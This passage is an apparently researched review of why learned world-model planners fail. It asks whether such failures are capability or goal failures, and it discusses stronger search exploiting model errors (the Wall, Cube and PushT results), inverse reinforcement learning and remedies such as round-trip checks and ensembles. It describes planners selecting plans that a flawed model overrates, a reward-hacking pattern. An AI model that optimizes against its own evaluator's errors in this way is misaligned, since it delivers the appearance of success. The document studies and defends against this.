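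On 168 new Metaworld tasks, where predictions were the problem, averaging the 30 nearest demonstrations solved 127 tasks. Letting the model choose one of those 30 solved 84 or 87, depending on which model was used. Someone told only that the planner lacked capability might reasonably have given the search more computing power, which helped little on these tasks.

Other results make the diagnosis look less useful. Quadrupling CEM's samples on PushT repaired search failures and scoring failures at about the same rate (16 of 52 and 3 of 10). Much of the benefit of averaging came from knowing where the robot's hand should end up. When the researchers picked demonstrations by starting position alone, averaging solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. An engineer who compared success rates, without diagnosing anything, would have chosen correctly between the warm start and averaging in every setting. Jia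 and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnosis explains these decisions rather than improving them.

The label had some predictive value for individual failures. In 188 cases, only one of the two fixes, the warm start or averaging, repaired the failure. The label correctly predicted which one in 151 of those cases, compared with about 136 when the researchers shuffled the labels. The effect was clear for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM.

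A separate category makes one risk easier to predict. Improving one part of an incompetent system usually improves the whole system, or at least does not make it worse. But with an imperfect predictor, a stronger search can lower the true return, as in the example of the 300 plans when the unfamiliar ones are worse. Treating the problem as a goal failure would not reveal this risk either, because inspecting the reward would turn up nothing wrong.

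Defenders of the capability label can accept this risk and still call the failure a subtype of capability failure with an unusual cause, because the three parts don't contribute to it equally. Correcting the robot's model removes the failure however hard the planner searches, while only restricting the search or changing the reward leaves a false prediction that another task may bring out again. Overfitting also depends on an interaction, between the data and the learner, but researchers don't treat it as a third kind of failure alongside those of skill and goals. The error model of Jia and colleagues also supports this view, because it explains both of their regimes by the size of the prediction errors relative to the gaps between plans.

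The subtype view is more convincing than a third category on the same level as the other two. Search and prediction are both skills, and a fault in the cost is close to what others call a goal failure, so the three-fault scheme mostly divides the capability label more finely. But the plain capability label leaves out how the two skills interact. Because no learned model is accurate everywhere, engineers have to decide how hard to search given how accurate the model is, and they can't decide this by testing the planner or the model alone.

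## Whether a wrong belief can be told from a wrong goal

Some people call the warehouse robot's crash a capability failure because the reward inside the robot is correct, while others call it a goal failure because of where the robot goes. They disagree about whether a system's components or its behavior determines its goal. Both ways of identifying a goal can be tested on robots that behave identically but differ inside.

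### Three robots at the same door

Suppose three robots all drive at the glass door, break, and earn a true return of 0. All of them predict and score the shelves and the corridor correctly, but each overrates the door for a different reason:

- The misinformed robot is the original one, with a false prediction and the right reward.
- The wreck-seeking robot, also familiar by now, predicts the crash correctly but has a reward of 0.9 per step for lying broken.
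- The confused robot predicts a garbled picture, in which the glass is both whole and shattered and the robot stands on both sides of it. Its reward head scores real wrecks at 0, as it should, but scores this picture at 0.9.

Each robot therefore values the door at 8.1 and the corridor at 5.4, and picks the door. An engineer can find the fault by replacing one component at a time with a correct version and rerunning the planner.

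| Robot | Predicted result at the door | True return as built | True return with correct dynamics | True return with correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | Early delivery | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Wreck-seeking | Broken robot | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Confused | Garbled picture | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The misinformed robot avoids the wreck only if its dynamics model is corrected, while the wreck-seeking robot needs a corrected reward. Either correction is enough for the confused robot. With correct dynamics, it predicts a wreck and scores it at 0. With a reward that gives the garbled picture less than 0.6 per step, it prefers the corridor.

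A fourth robot might need both repairs. Suppose its model wrongly predicts early delivery at the door and its reward head also scores wrecks at 0.9. With only the dynamics corrected, the robot predicts a wreck but scores it as highly as a delivery. With only the reward corrected, it still predicts a delivery. Neither correction alone changes the robot's choice, so an engineer who tried only single replacements would conclude that neither component mattered.

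Replacing a component also requires a correct one to substitute for it. In simulation, the simulator can supply the correct dynamics. Jia and colleagues in effect did this on Metaworld, where the same cost function was reliable when applied to real outcomes but no better than chance when applied to predicted ones.

### What an impossible state is worth

The confused robot's crash needed both the garbled prediction and the high score, so neither is solely to blame. The misinformed robot's crash needed a high score too, but 0.9 is the right score for early delivery, so its reward isn't at fault. The confused robot's reward head is harder to judge. The owner's wishes rank things that can happen in a warehouse, so they don't give a right score for the garbled picture, which shows something that can't happen there.

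*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes this problem using Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot costs 1 point, a hit in the middle of a target earns 20, and any other hit earns 10. The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from the 7-by-5-pixel patch around it, which is too small to show both a bullet and the relevant part of the target. After a hit, the model therefore generates an image that never occurs in the game. Talvitie points out that a reward function could give this image any value and still be perfectly accurate for every state the game can reach. Data about real states and their rewards therefore can't determine what value the image should have.

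His proposal is to score an impossible state by what really happens after the same actions. In Shooter, that means 20 points for the flawed image if the bullet really hit the middle of the target. For a deterministic environment, and action sequences that don't depend on what the agent sees along the way, he proves that the average error in predicted return is at most

Σ γ^(t−1) · E|R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t)|

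The sum runs over the steps t of the rollout. R is the true reward, R̂ the learned one, s_t the real state and z_t the state the model predicts after the same actions. This bound treats a wrong state as harmless if its reward is right, whereas the usual bounds treat every wrong state as a maximal error.

For the confused robot, z is the garbled picture and s is the wreck. Their scores differ by 0.9 per step, which adds up to 8.1 over the robot's future. If the head scored the picture at 0, the error would be zero, but the prediction would still be nonsense.

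This gives the garbled picture a correct value, but only for one flawed model. A retrained model might garble the door differently, and the head would then receive a picture nobody had scored. The engineer also has to know what really happens at the door, and would need the same knowledge to repair the dynamics. A blanket rule such as "score anything unfamiliar at 0" isn't safe either, because 0 is the best score available if the next reward consists only of penalties.

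The same proposal goes wrong for the misinformed robot. The model predicts early delivery but the real result is a wreck, so the head should score early delivery at 0. But if the warehouse also has an open gate that really allows early delivery, the right score for that state is 0.9. The head can't give one state both scores, so the fault lies in the dynamics. Talvitie concludes that once a model class can't represent the environment perfectly, learning the dynamics and learning the reward are "inherently entangled". The robot examples suggest more narrowly that the two are hard to separate where the model predicts states that never occur, but much easier where it predicts a state that can occur but isn't the one that follows.

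### The surprise test

Another way to distinguish the robots is to compare what each predicted with what it then observes. The misinformed robot predicted a delivery and the confused robot predicted a garbled picture, but both observe a wreck. The wreck-seeking robot predicted a wreck and observes one. A mismatch therefore points to a false belief, if "belief" just means what the world model predicts.

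Comparing predicted and actual scores, as well as states, helps. Using their own rewards, the misinformed and confused robots score the real outcome lower than the one they predicted, but the wreck-seeking robot does not. The robot with both faults observes a state it didn't predict, but its score stays at 8.1 because it values the wreck as highly as the delivery it expected. Comparing only states would reveal its false belief but miss its bad reward.

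The test fails if the system never observes the outcome, for example because the crash smashes the robot's camera or the damage happens in another room after the recording has ended. It also fails if the encoder gives a wreck and a delivery nearly the same numbers, because the robot then can't tell them apart.

A wreck can also suggest a wrong belief when there is none. Suppose the door gives way nine times in ten, and the model predicts this correctly. The predicted return is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is higher than the corridor's, so driving at the door is sensible. The robot will still be wrecked one time in ten, even though all its beliefs were true. It takes repeated trials to distinguish bad luck from an error in the model, and each failed trial wrecks another robot.

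The robot also cannot run the test in advance by consulting its own model. Tian and colleagues report that the released image-based world models they studied cannot detect plans that exploit the models' errors. Engineers therefore need a simulator, an outside observer or a spare robot to run the test.

### What a single crash reveals

An observer who can't look inside the robots has much less evidence. The table shows the probability of driving at the door for each combination of two possible goals and two possible beliefs, calculated with the exponential rule used earlier.

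| Belief about the door | Goal: deliver | Goal: lie broken |
|---|---|---|
| It leads to a wreck | 0.004 | 0.999 |
| It leads to early delivery | 0.937 | 0.333 |

The crash all but rules out a robot that wants to deliver and knows about glass. But it barely distinguishes a robot with the right goal and a false belief (0.937) from one with the wrong goal and a true belief (0.999). If all four combinations were equally likely beforehand, the observer should now give these two explanations probabilities of about 41% and 44%. If the observer was 95% sure from the start that the robot wanted to deliver, the probability of the right goal and a false belief rises to about 93%, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior.

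*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models human observers as making this kind of joint inference, weighing each pair of goal and beliefs by its prior probability and by how well it explains the actions. Its calculations assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly. Under that assumption, only the top row of the table applies, and the crash is strong evidence that the robot wanted to break.

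Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from observed behavior, usually relies on a similar assumption. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an IRL algorithm generally has to specify the transitions and the discount factor correctly to guarantee that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one. The paper adds that a nearly correct specification will presumably give a similar reward. This offers little reassurance in the case of the misinformed robot, because its world model is nearly correct everywhere except at the door, which is where the robot goes.

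### Why more watching may not help

More observations can help if the observer already trusts some of the robot's beliefs. If the glass door is closed off and the robot can take either the corridor or a ramp that would break it, a robot that wants to be broken takes the ramp, and one that wants to deliver takes the corridor. This test works only if the second robot knows that the ramp would break it. If its model also predicts early delivery at the bottom of the ramp, it will take the ramp too. Whatever wreck a wreck-seeking robot chooses, a robot with the right goal would choose the same one given some false belief.

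Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They discuss humans, but the mathematics applies to any system that maps situations to actions. Their planner, p, is everything that turns a reward R into a policy, including biases and false beliefs, so it corresponds to the robot's search and world model together. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove (Theorem 1) that for every policy and every reward, there is a planner such that the pair explains the policy, because p can be defined to produce π whatever the reward is.

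The observer in this theorem already knows what the agent would do in every state, so watching longer would add no information. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that explains a policy can be run to produce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, plus a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The degenerate pair is therefore always among the simplest.

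Favoring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner seeks the lowest return instead of the highest, its behavior stays the same. The misinformed robot could therefore be a robot whose goal is to avoid deliveries but which always picks the action it expects to serve that goal worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Humans evidently share some, since they often agree about what others want. A less secure part of the argument is the claim that sensible explanations of human behavior are more complex than degenerate ones, a conjecture they support with qualitative arguments. The same claim may well be false for a robot with a short reward formula, whose true explanation could be as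 simple as the degenerate ones. But if they were equally simple, simplicity still wouldn't identify the true one.

An engineer with access to the robot can swap its reward and see how the planner responds to several rewards, while Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees its response to only one. If the planner ignored the reward, a swap would change nothing, but the warehouse robot went from the shelves to the door when its reward changed. The response to swapped rewards is a good reason to give the components more weight than behavior under a single reward. The label "reward" is justified because changing that component redirects the robot as a change of goal should.

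### Finding false beliefs with known rewards

If the goal is known, behavior can reveal beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this to explain why people make apparently foolish choices. They assume that a person acts nearly optimally according to a mistaken internal model of the dynamics, T. Their method has two stages:

1. Record the person's actions on several tasks whose rewards are known. Then search for the T under which those actions are most probable, by the same exponential rule.
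2. Hold that T fixed and use it to infer what the person wants on tasks where the reward is unknown.

The researchers first tried this in a grid world, on a simulated user whose internal model was wrong in a known way. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, inferred the wrong rewards. IRL recovered accurate rewards when it used the learned internal dynamics instead. A competing method that estimated rewards and dynamics jointly did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

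Even when the rewards are known, a person's actions on one task aren't enough to identify their beliefs about the dynamics. Anything they do on that task fits a belief that every action leads straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule out this explanation, because the same dynamics have to account for the person's actions on all of them. In the grid world, the estimates of T became more accurate as the number of tasks grew.

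To test whether the warehouse robot knows about glass, an engineer could run a second task in simulation that rewards it only for lying broken, at 0.9 per step. A robot that knows about glass would choose the door about 99.9% of the time. The misinformed robot predicts no wreck from any action, so it would choose the door only one time in three. If the robot goes elsewhere, that single choice favors the false-belief explanation by about 1,100 to 1.

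Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on the Lunar Lander game, where each of nine landing sites was a separate task. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm found that their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistance program then worked out where each player expected the craft to go and chose the thrusters that would take it there in the real game. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

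This is only indirect evidence for the inferred beliefs, because nobody knows what the players' internal models were. Assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier regardless of what the players believed. The method fitted at most seven parameters on continuous tasks such as this one, while a neural world model may be wrong in millions of ways.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a theoretical counterpart. Planning derives behavior from a model and a goal, and IRL derives the goal from behavior and a model. They complete the triangle by deriving a model from behavior and known goals. Their algorithm offers an agent pairs of alternative goals and infers from its choices which one is more likely to succeed. Suppose the agent can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, with a success rate at least 1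 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability of a transition with true probability P is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.11. The guarantee assumes the agent is competent at all the goals involved, and a robot that drives into glass is not. Even for competent agents, the relative error can be very large when P is small, so an agent may do well at almost everything while its model is badly wrong about rare events.

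### Predicting what a system will do elsewhere

One might instead set aside naming the fault and try only to predict what the system will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far observed behavior allows this. They call an AI "grounded" in an environment if it has correct beliefs about the effects of every decision available there.

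In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients in its training environment. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the training data but disagree about the new patients. In one model, treatment 1 works for these patients 80% of the time and treatment 0 works 20% of the time. In the other, treatment 1 works 40% of the time and treatment 0 works 80% of the time. Treatment 1 is the better choice in training under both models, so the AI's past behavior doesn't show which model it has learned.

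The paper expresses this uncertainty as a range for the AI's preference gap, which is the success rate the AI expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0. To be sure that the AI won't choose treatment 0, an observer needs the bottom of this range to be above 0. The lowest possible gap is −1.

| What the observer assumes | Lower bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Beliefs are exact in training, and the goal is known | −0.4 |
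| Beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation | −0.55 |
| When the outcome is good by the known goal, it is good by the AI's own goal at least 90% of the time | −0.64 |
| The AI's own goal may have no connection with the known one | −1 |

Uncertainty about either a planner's beliefs or its goals widens the range of decisions an observer must consider possible, so an observer who only wants to predict the planner's decisions gains from reducing either. Theorem 3 implies that if the observer knows part of the environment will change but not how, past behavior does not rule out any decision.

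The warehouse robot doesn't meet even the first assumption, because its model of the door was never correct. Bellot and colleagues think their results help justify efforts to design and infer world models directly. Doing so is unusually practical for planners, because their world model is already a separate component that engineers can query about any action.

Most systems offer no such access. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) observes that it is "often hard to distinguish" goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, and cites an interview with the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who made the same point. One reason she gives is that researchers can observe only what a system does, so they can't know which goal it has learned, if any. Another is that in real settings a wrong goal may lead to incompetence. Her example is an image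 classifier that learned to call tumors malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. It is bad at detecting cancer because it competently detects rulers instead.

One could say that this classifier falsely believes that rulers indicate cancer, or that it has learned the goal of finding rulers. Unlike the three robots, it has no separate world model or reward that an engineer could replace to decide between the two descriptions. Either way, the natural remedy would be more varied training images.

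## What more search, better models and feedback do to the failure

Engineers can improve a planner's search, its world model and its supply of new observations separately, and the results should differ depending on the kind of failure. If the failure is ordinary incompetence, each improvement should make it rarer. If the planner has a wrong goal, a better world model should leave its true return low or reduce it further. If the cause is searching hard over an imperfect model, a better model should help, but a longer search may hurt.

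### A longer search can lose a good plan

Benchmarks usually execute only a search's final plan, so they don't show whether an earlier plan would have worked. Tian and colleagues executed CEM's plan after each of its 30 rounds, starting from the same simulated state each time. On Wall with DINO-WM, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 rounds, the success rate was 0.28.

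CEM found a working plan in at least one round for 122 of the 148 Wall problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122. On all 61 problems where the researchers could compare the two plans, the failing one had the lower predicted cost. The search had replaced working plans with plans that the model overrated.

To see how this happens, the researchers executed 50 candidates from the same round and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10, when two candidates differed in predicted cost, an average of 85% of that difference carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, and the rest was model error. One likely reason is that the candidates become more alike as CEM's distribution narrows, so the real differences between them shrink while the errors remain.

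Tian and colleagues repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. LeWM is the model from *LeWorldModel*. MPPI is a planner that averages all its samples, giving more weight to better-scoring ones, instead of keeping only the best. Cube and Reacher involve robot arms, while TwoRoom and PointMaze are navigation tasks.

| Task | World model | Planner | Share lost | Problems solved in some round that the final plan failed |
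|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
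| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

With a longer search, seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. DINO-WM lost none on PushT, which agrees with the larger-search test by Jia and colleagues, where extra samples helped on that task.

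The plain capability label fits the Wall result poorly, since more rounds of a working search made the planner worse. Tripling the number of candidates per round raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.45, which could be chance. The goal label fits better if the planner's goal is its effective objective, the predicted return, because a system that gets better at pursuing a wrong objective should do worse on the right one. But we would also expect this result if search and model error cause the failure together, so evidence about search can't settle the question by itself.

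### Bad plans with realistic predictions

If the planner could recognize the bad plans, it could discard them. Tian and colleagues took problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round and tested whether several warning scores separate later plans that still work from those that fail. They measured the separation by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
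| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty detectors | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores in the first three rows use only the model's predictions, and they do little better than guessing. The planner has already optimized those predictions to look like success. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image would be, as did 95% of those on Cube.

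These planners are therefore more like the misinformed robot, which predicts an ordinary delivery, than the confused robot, whose picture is garbled. The model usually predicts a final state that could really occur, so the fault is in its dynamics.

Limiting every action to the range of the training data helps only in part. On Wall, it raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, where only 3% of actions had been outside the range, the share of lost problems stayed at 16% because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts. On TwoRoom, the limit cut the share of lost problems from 7% to 1%, but overall success fell from 0.77 to 0.70 because the planner found fewer good plans in the first place.

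### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues' remedy is to check whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. They train a small network to infer the action that led from one state to the next. If a plan calls for a long move but the predicted states look like the result of a short one, the actions and states don't match. They call this the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back to actions.

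The world models in these tests predict one state for every five actions. Moving right and then up leads to the same place as moving up and then right, so two states can't reveal each action in between. In TwoRoom, a network predicted the sum of the five actions almost perfectly but did no better on the individual actions than guessing their average. The check therefore compares only the sums. It adds a penalty to the predicted cost ĉ(a) of each plan a:

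checked cost = ĉ(a) + λ · r(a)

Here r(a) is the average squared difference between the planned sums and the sums the network reads back. The weight λ rescales the penalty in each round to suit the spread of the predicted costs. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.8, while a good plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a mismatch of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the checked costs are 0.5 and 0.35, so the planner picks the good plan.

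With this check, CEM's success rate on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 10%. Success on Cube rose from 0.64 to 0.79, and success on Wall with MPPI and JEPA-WM rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time where the researchers measured it. Even with the check, more search could still reduce success. On Wall, the success rate was lower after 60 rounds (0.65) than after 30.

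The check can lower success when the model is already good enough. It brought no significant gain to the six combinations that rarely lost a solved problem, and success sometimes fell, from 0.67 to 0.52 for JEPA-WM on PushT and from 1.00 to 0.92 for DINO-WM on PointMaze.

The check changes which plans the search prefers without changing the world model or the reward, just as restricting the warehouse robot to recorded actions does. This supports treating the interaction as something separate. Defenders of the capability label can reply that the added network holds knowledge about how actions change states, which the planner had been using poorly.

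### The faulty labels behind the Wall failures

The researchers also found why the failures on Wall were so frequent. In the released training data, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and it predicted only half the actual change in the agent's position for each action. CEM exploited this error with actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because that data had the same mistake.

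When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success without the round-trip check rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. On a set of 50 problems, a model fine-tuned the same way on the original positions reached a success rate of 0.42, compared with 0.84 for the one trained on corrected positions. The improvement therefore came from the correction rather than the extra training.

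This is strong evidence for the capability label. The search was the same, the planner still minimized its distance from the goal, and most failures disappeared once the model had accurate information about movement. It also limits what we can conclude about other tasks from the Wall figures, because a mistake in one dataset caused much of the problem. But that mistake doesn't explain the losses on Cube or Reacher.

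A model that predicts better on average isn't always safer to search, because safety depends on whether its predictions improve for the plans that the search will choose. On TwoRoom, the researchers recalculated the statistics that some of LeWM's layers use to rescale their inputs. The model's validation loss, its average error on held-out data, fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of solved problems that CEM lost rose slightly, from 7% to 10%, and success was almost unchanged.

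### Retraining on the planner's failures

One way to find those plans is to execute them. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a network called RP1 to revise a plan eight times. At each step, RP1 receives the plan's predicted score and the direction of small changes that would improve it. RP1 learned entirely inside a frozen world model, so it could learn to exploit the model's errors.

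On Cube, it apparently did. Sommer and Schilling examined RP1's failures and found that LeWM predicted the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. They write that "no improvement in search can fix such hallucinations". They therefore collected 3,600 episodes by running the trained planner in the simulator, fine-tuned the world model on an equal mix of these and the original expert data, and then retrained the planner.

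The table shows results for LeWM and a second world model, PLDM. Doing nothing counts as a success in 56% of these episodes, so the last two columns give the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that the planner gained.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Gain over doing nothing, before | Gain over doing nothing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
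| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The failure rate fell by about a third with LeWM and by more than half with PLDM. False predictions of successful grasps also became much rarer in LeWM. The PLDM result came after a second round of data collection and retraining, but a second round didn't improve LeWM further. Sommer and Schilling say the method reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and they can't yet characterize when exploitation returns.

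The improvement is expected if the failure is one of capability, but the experiment changed the planner as well as the model, and fine-tuning altered both the model's encoder and its dynamics. The comparison also doesn't show whether the same amount of new data from another source would have helped as much as data from the planner's own failures.

### Adapting the dynamics with a frozen reward head

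Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, came closer to isolating the dynamics. They trained a LeWM world model and a reward head for each of four simulated tasks, then made two versions of each task with different physics. In one version of PushT, every commanded movement is rotated by 90 degrees. In one version of Cube, commands take effect one step late and along the wrong axes.

The planner then ran for 500 episodes under the new physics. After each block of five actions, it compared the predicted state with the observed one, and at regular intervals the method updated the dynamics predictor to reduce the difference. The encoder and the reward head stayed frozen, and the planner received no reward from the environment. Any change in how it ranked plans therefore came from the updates to the dynamics predictor.

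Results improved under all eight changes. The average score, where 1 is the maximum, rose from 0.267 with the frozen model to 0.678 with adaptation, and the error in predicted states fell by 83% on average. The 0.678 is slightly inflated because it uses the best of ten evaluations for each change, and the average over the whole adaptation period was 0.571. As a control, the researchers continued training under the original physics and found no consistent benefit, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

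They also show pairs of plans that the frozen model ranks in the wrong order and the adapted model ranks correctly. These inversions fit the definition of exploitable models, and changing the dynamics but not the reward removes them. If the reward head had been the main problem, better dynamics should have helped little or made matters worse.

This experiment supports the capability label only for the failures it created. Zhang and colleagues changed the physics and kept the task, so they built the fault into the dynamics. A reward swap would change the task and keep the physics. Rotating every command by 90 degrees also makes the model mispredict nearly all plans, so the frozen planner may fail simply because its predictions are wrong, without exploiting the errors.

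On PushT, the reward head also contributed to the failure, because it was trained on few good outcomes and scored them too low. Even under the original physics, the planner never fully solved the task. With a reward head trained on more balanced data, the planner's score rose from 0.268 to 0.314, but it still never fully solved the task.

### What fresh observations correct

Replanning from new observations corrects a planner's mistaken belief about where it is, but the next search still uses the same world model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the frozen planner replanned after every five actions and still did badly. Its observations repeatedly contradicted its predictions, but the model did not change. When the researchers updated the model but restored the original at the start of each episode, the best score averaged 0.289, compared with 0.729 when they kept the updates.

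Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured the effect of feedback directly. They ran CEM on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. They ran 20 episodes per task and gave the planner a picture of the completed task as its goal. One version of the planner saw only the first image and then planned from its own predictions, while the other received a new image after every step.

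| Steps predicted per plan | Success without new images | Success with new images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 30% |
| 30 | 36% | 52% |

Feedback helped in both cases, which suggests that accumulating errors caused some of the failures. But it helped little with five-step rollouts, for a reason unrelated to exploitation. The researchers kept the five-step rollouts but replaced the world model with the simulator itself, so every prediction was correct. Success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at the longer distance.

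The score caused this failure. The planner picks the five steps that bring it closest to the picture of the target, but a robot arm may have to move away from an object before it can grasp it. In a drawer-closing task with the target twenty steps away, about 75% of random action sequences scored higher than the expert's. When the model predicted all twenty steps, the expert's sequence scored higher than every random one.

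Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee useful distances between states. Stretching some of the numbers that represent a state changes these distances, but the predictions remain exactly right if the encoder and the dynamics both use the stretched numbers. The closer of two goals in one model can therefore be the farther one in another, even if both models predict perfectly. In TwoRoom with distant goals, CEM succeeded 13% of the time when it used distance and 73% when it used a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. On Reacher, however, CEM did worse with the learned estimate.

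So when a planner fails to reach a distant goal, the cause may not be its model. Alrasheed and colleagues raised the success rate with feedback from 30% to 76% by giving the planner intermediate targets five steps ahead, taken from an expert's demonstration. Making the dynamics predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend the distance over which five-step rollouts were useful.

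Longer rollouts leave more room for errors to build up. Without new images, lengthening rollouts from five steps to thirty cut success at closing a door from 85% to 35%, although it helped on average. On eight of the tasks, with targets and rollouts of twenty steps, planning succeeded 37% of the time with the learned model and 55% with the simulator. Prediction errors, including exploited ones, may explain part of that difference, but the two planners also used different scores.

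Feedback can also hide exploitation. Tian and colleagues tested CEM on Wall with a standard protocol that stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent replan. CEM's first plan solved only 54% of problems, but by its second plan it had succeeded on 88%. Replanning works here because a failed attempt in a simulated room does no lasting damage, whereas the warehouse robot cannot try again after it hits the glass.

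The fact that observations help at all is consistent with the planner having a false belief. A planner that wanted the bad outcome would use new observations to reach it more reliably.

### Ensembles, short rollouts and pessimism

Researchers have tried to prevent exploitation for years. PETS (2018) trains several models for the same job, called an ensemble, and carries their uncertainty through each rollout. MBPO (2019) keeps rollouts short so that errors have less time to grow. MOReL (2020) penalizes plans that enter regions where the model is uncertain, an approach called pessimism.

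Suppose the warehouse robot has five world models. Three predict early delivery at the glass door, and two predict a wreck. The average predicted return for the door is 0.6 × 8.1 = 4.86, less than the corridor's 5.4, so the robot takes the corridor. But if all five models learned from the same recordings and predict early delivery, the average is 8.1 and the robot drives at the glass.

Caution can also make the robot reject a good plan. If the door is really an open gate and the five models disagree about it in the same way, the robot still takes the corridor and forgoes 2.7 in true return. Short rollouts have a similar drawback. The theorem about safe horizons supports using them to limit exploitation, but they also caused the planner with the perfect simulator to miss distant goals.

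Tian and colleagues penalized plans on the Wall task when five predictors disagreed about them. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, a smaller improvement than the round-trip check achieved. Predictors trained on the same wrong position labels probably share some errors, and disagreement can't reveal an error they all make.

Tran and Yu (2026) tried a different kind of caution in *Second Thoughts*, restricting when a planner can override a learned policy. After the search, their method re-evaluates the chosen plan with new random rollouts, because selection inflates the search scores, and then evaluates the policy's own plan the same way. It executes the planned action only if the predicted advantage exceeds twice the standard deviation of the policy's returns.

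The researchers tested this from 1,800 simulated states, continuing for 50 steps each time. The table compares planning with and without the acceptance test.

| Without planning, the policy would have | States | Executing every plan | With the acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 746 | 31 successes lost | 13 successes lost |
| Failed | 1,054 | 25 successes gained | 44 successes gained |

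Executing every plan produced a net loss of six successes, while using the acceptance test produced a net gain of 31. In this case, rejecting plans didn't reduce the number of rescues. But the new rollouts come from the same world model, so they remove only the inflation due to random variation, and an error that the model makes every time will pass the test. Even among the tenth of plans with the largest predicted advantage relative to that variation, the planned action beat the policy's in only about 42% of cases.

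Alrasheed and colleagues restricted the search more tightly. They had a policy that follows language instructions propose eight action sequences at each step, and used the world model to choose among them. Success across the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On a subset of seven tasks, using more than sixteen proposals brought no further gain. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because the policy seldom proposed a useful action sequence.

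None of these remedies changes the task, and they help for different reasons, so their success doesn't favor one label over the others. Ensembles indicate where the model's predictions are uncertain, while acceptance tests and short lists of proposals limit how far the search can move from familiar behavior.

### Lost tasks and physical damage

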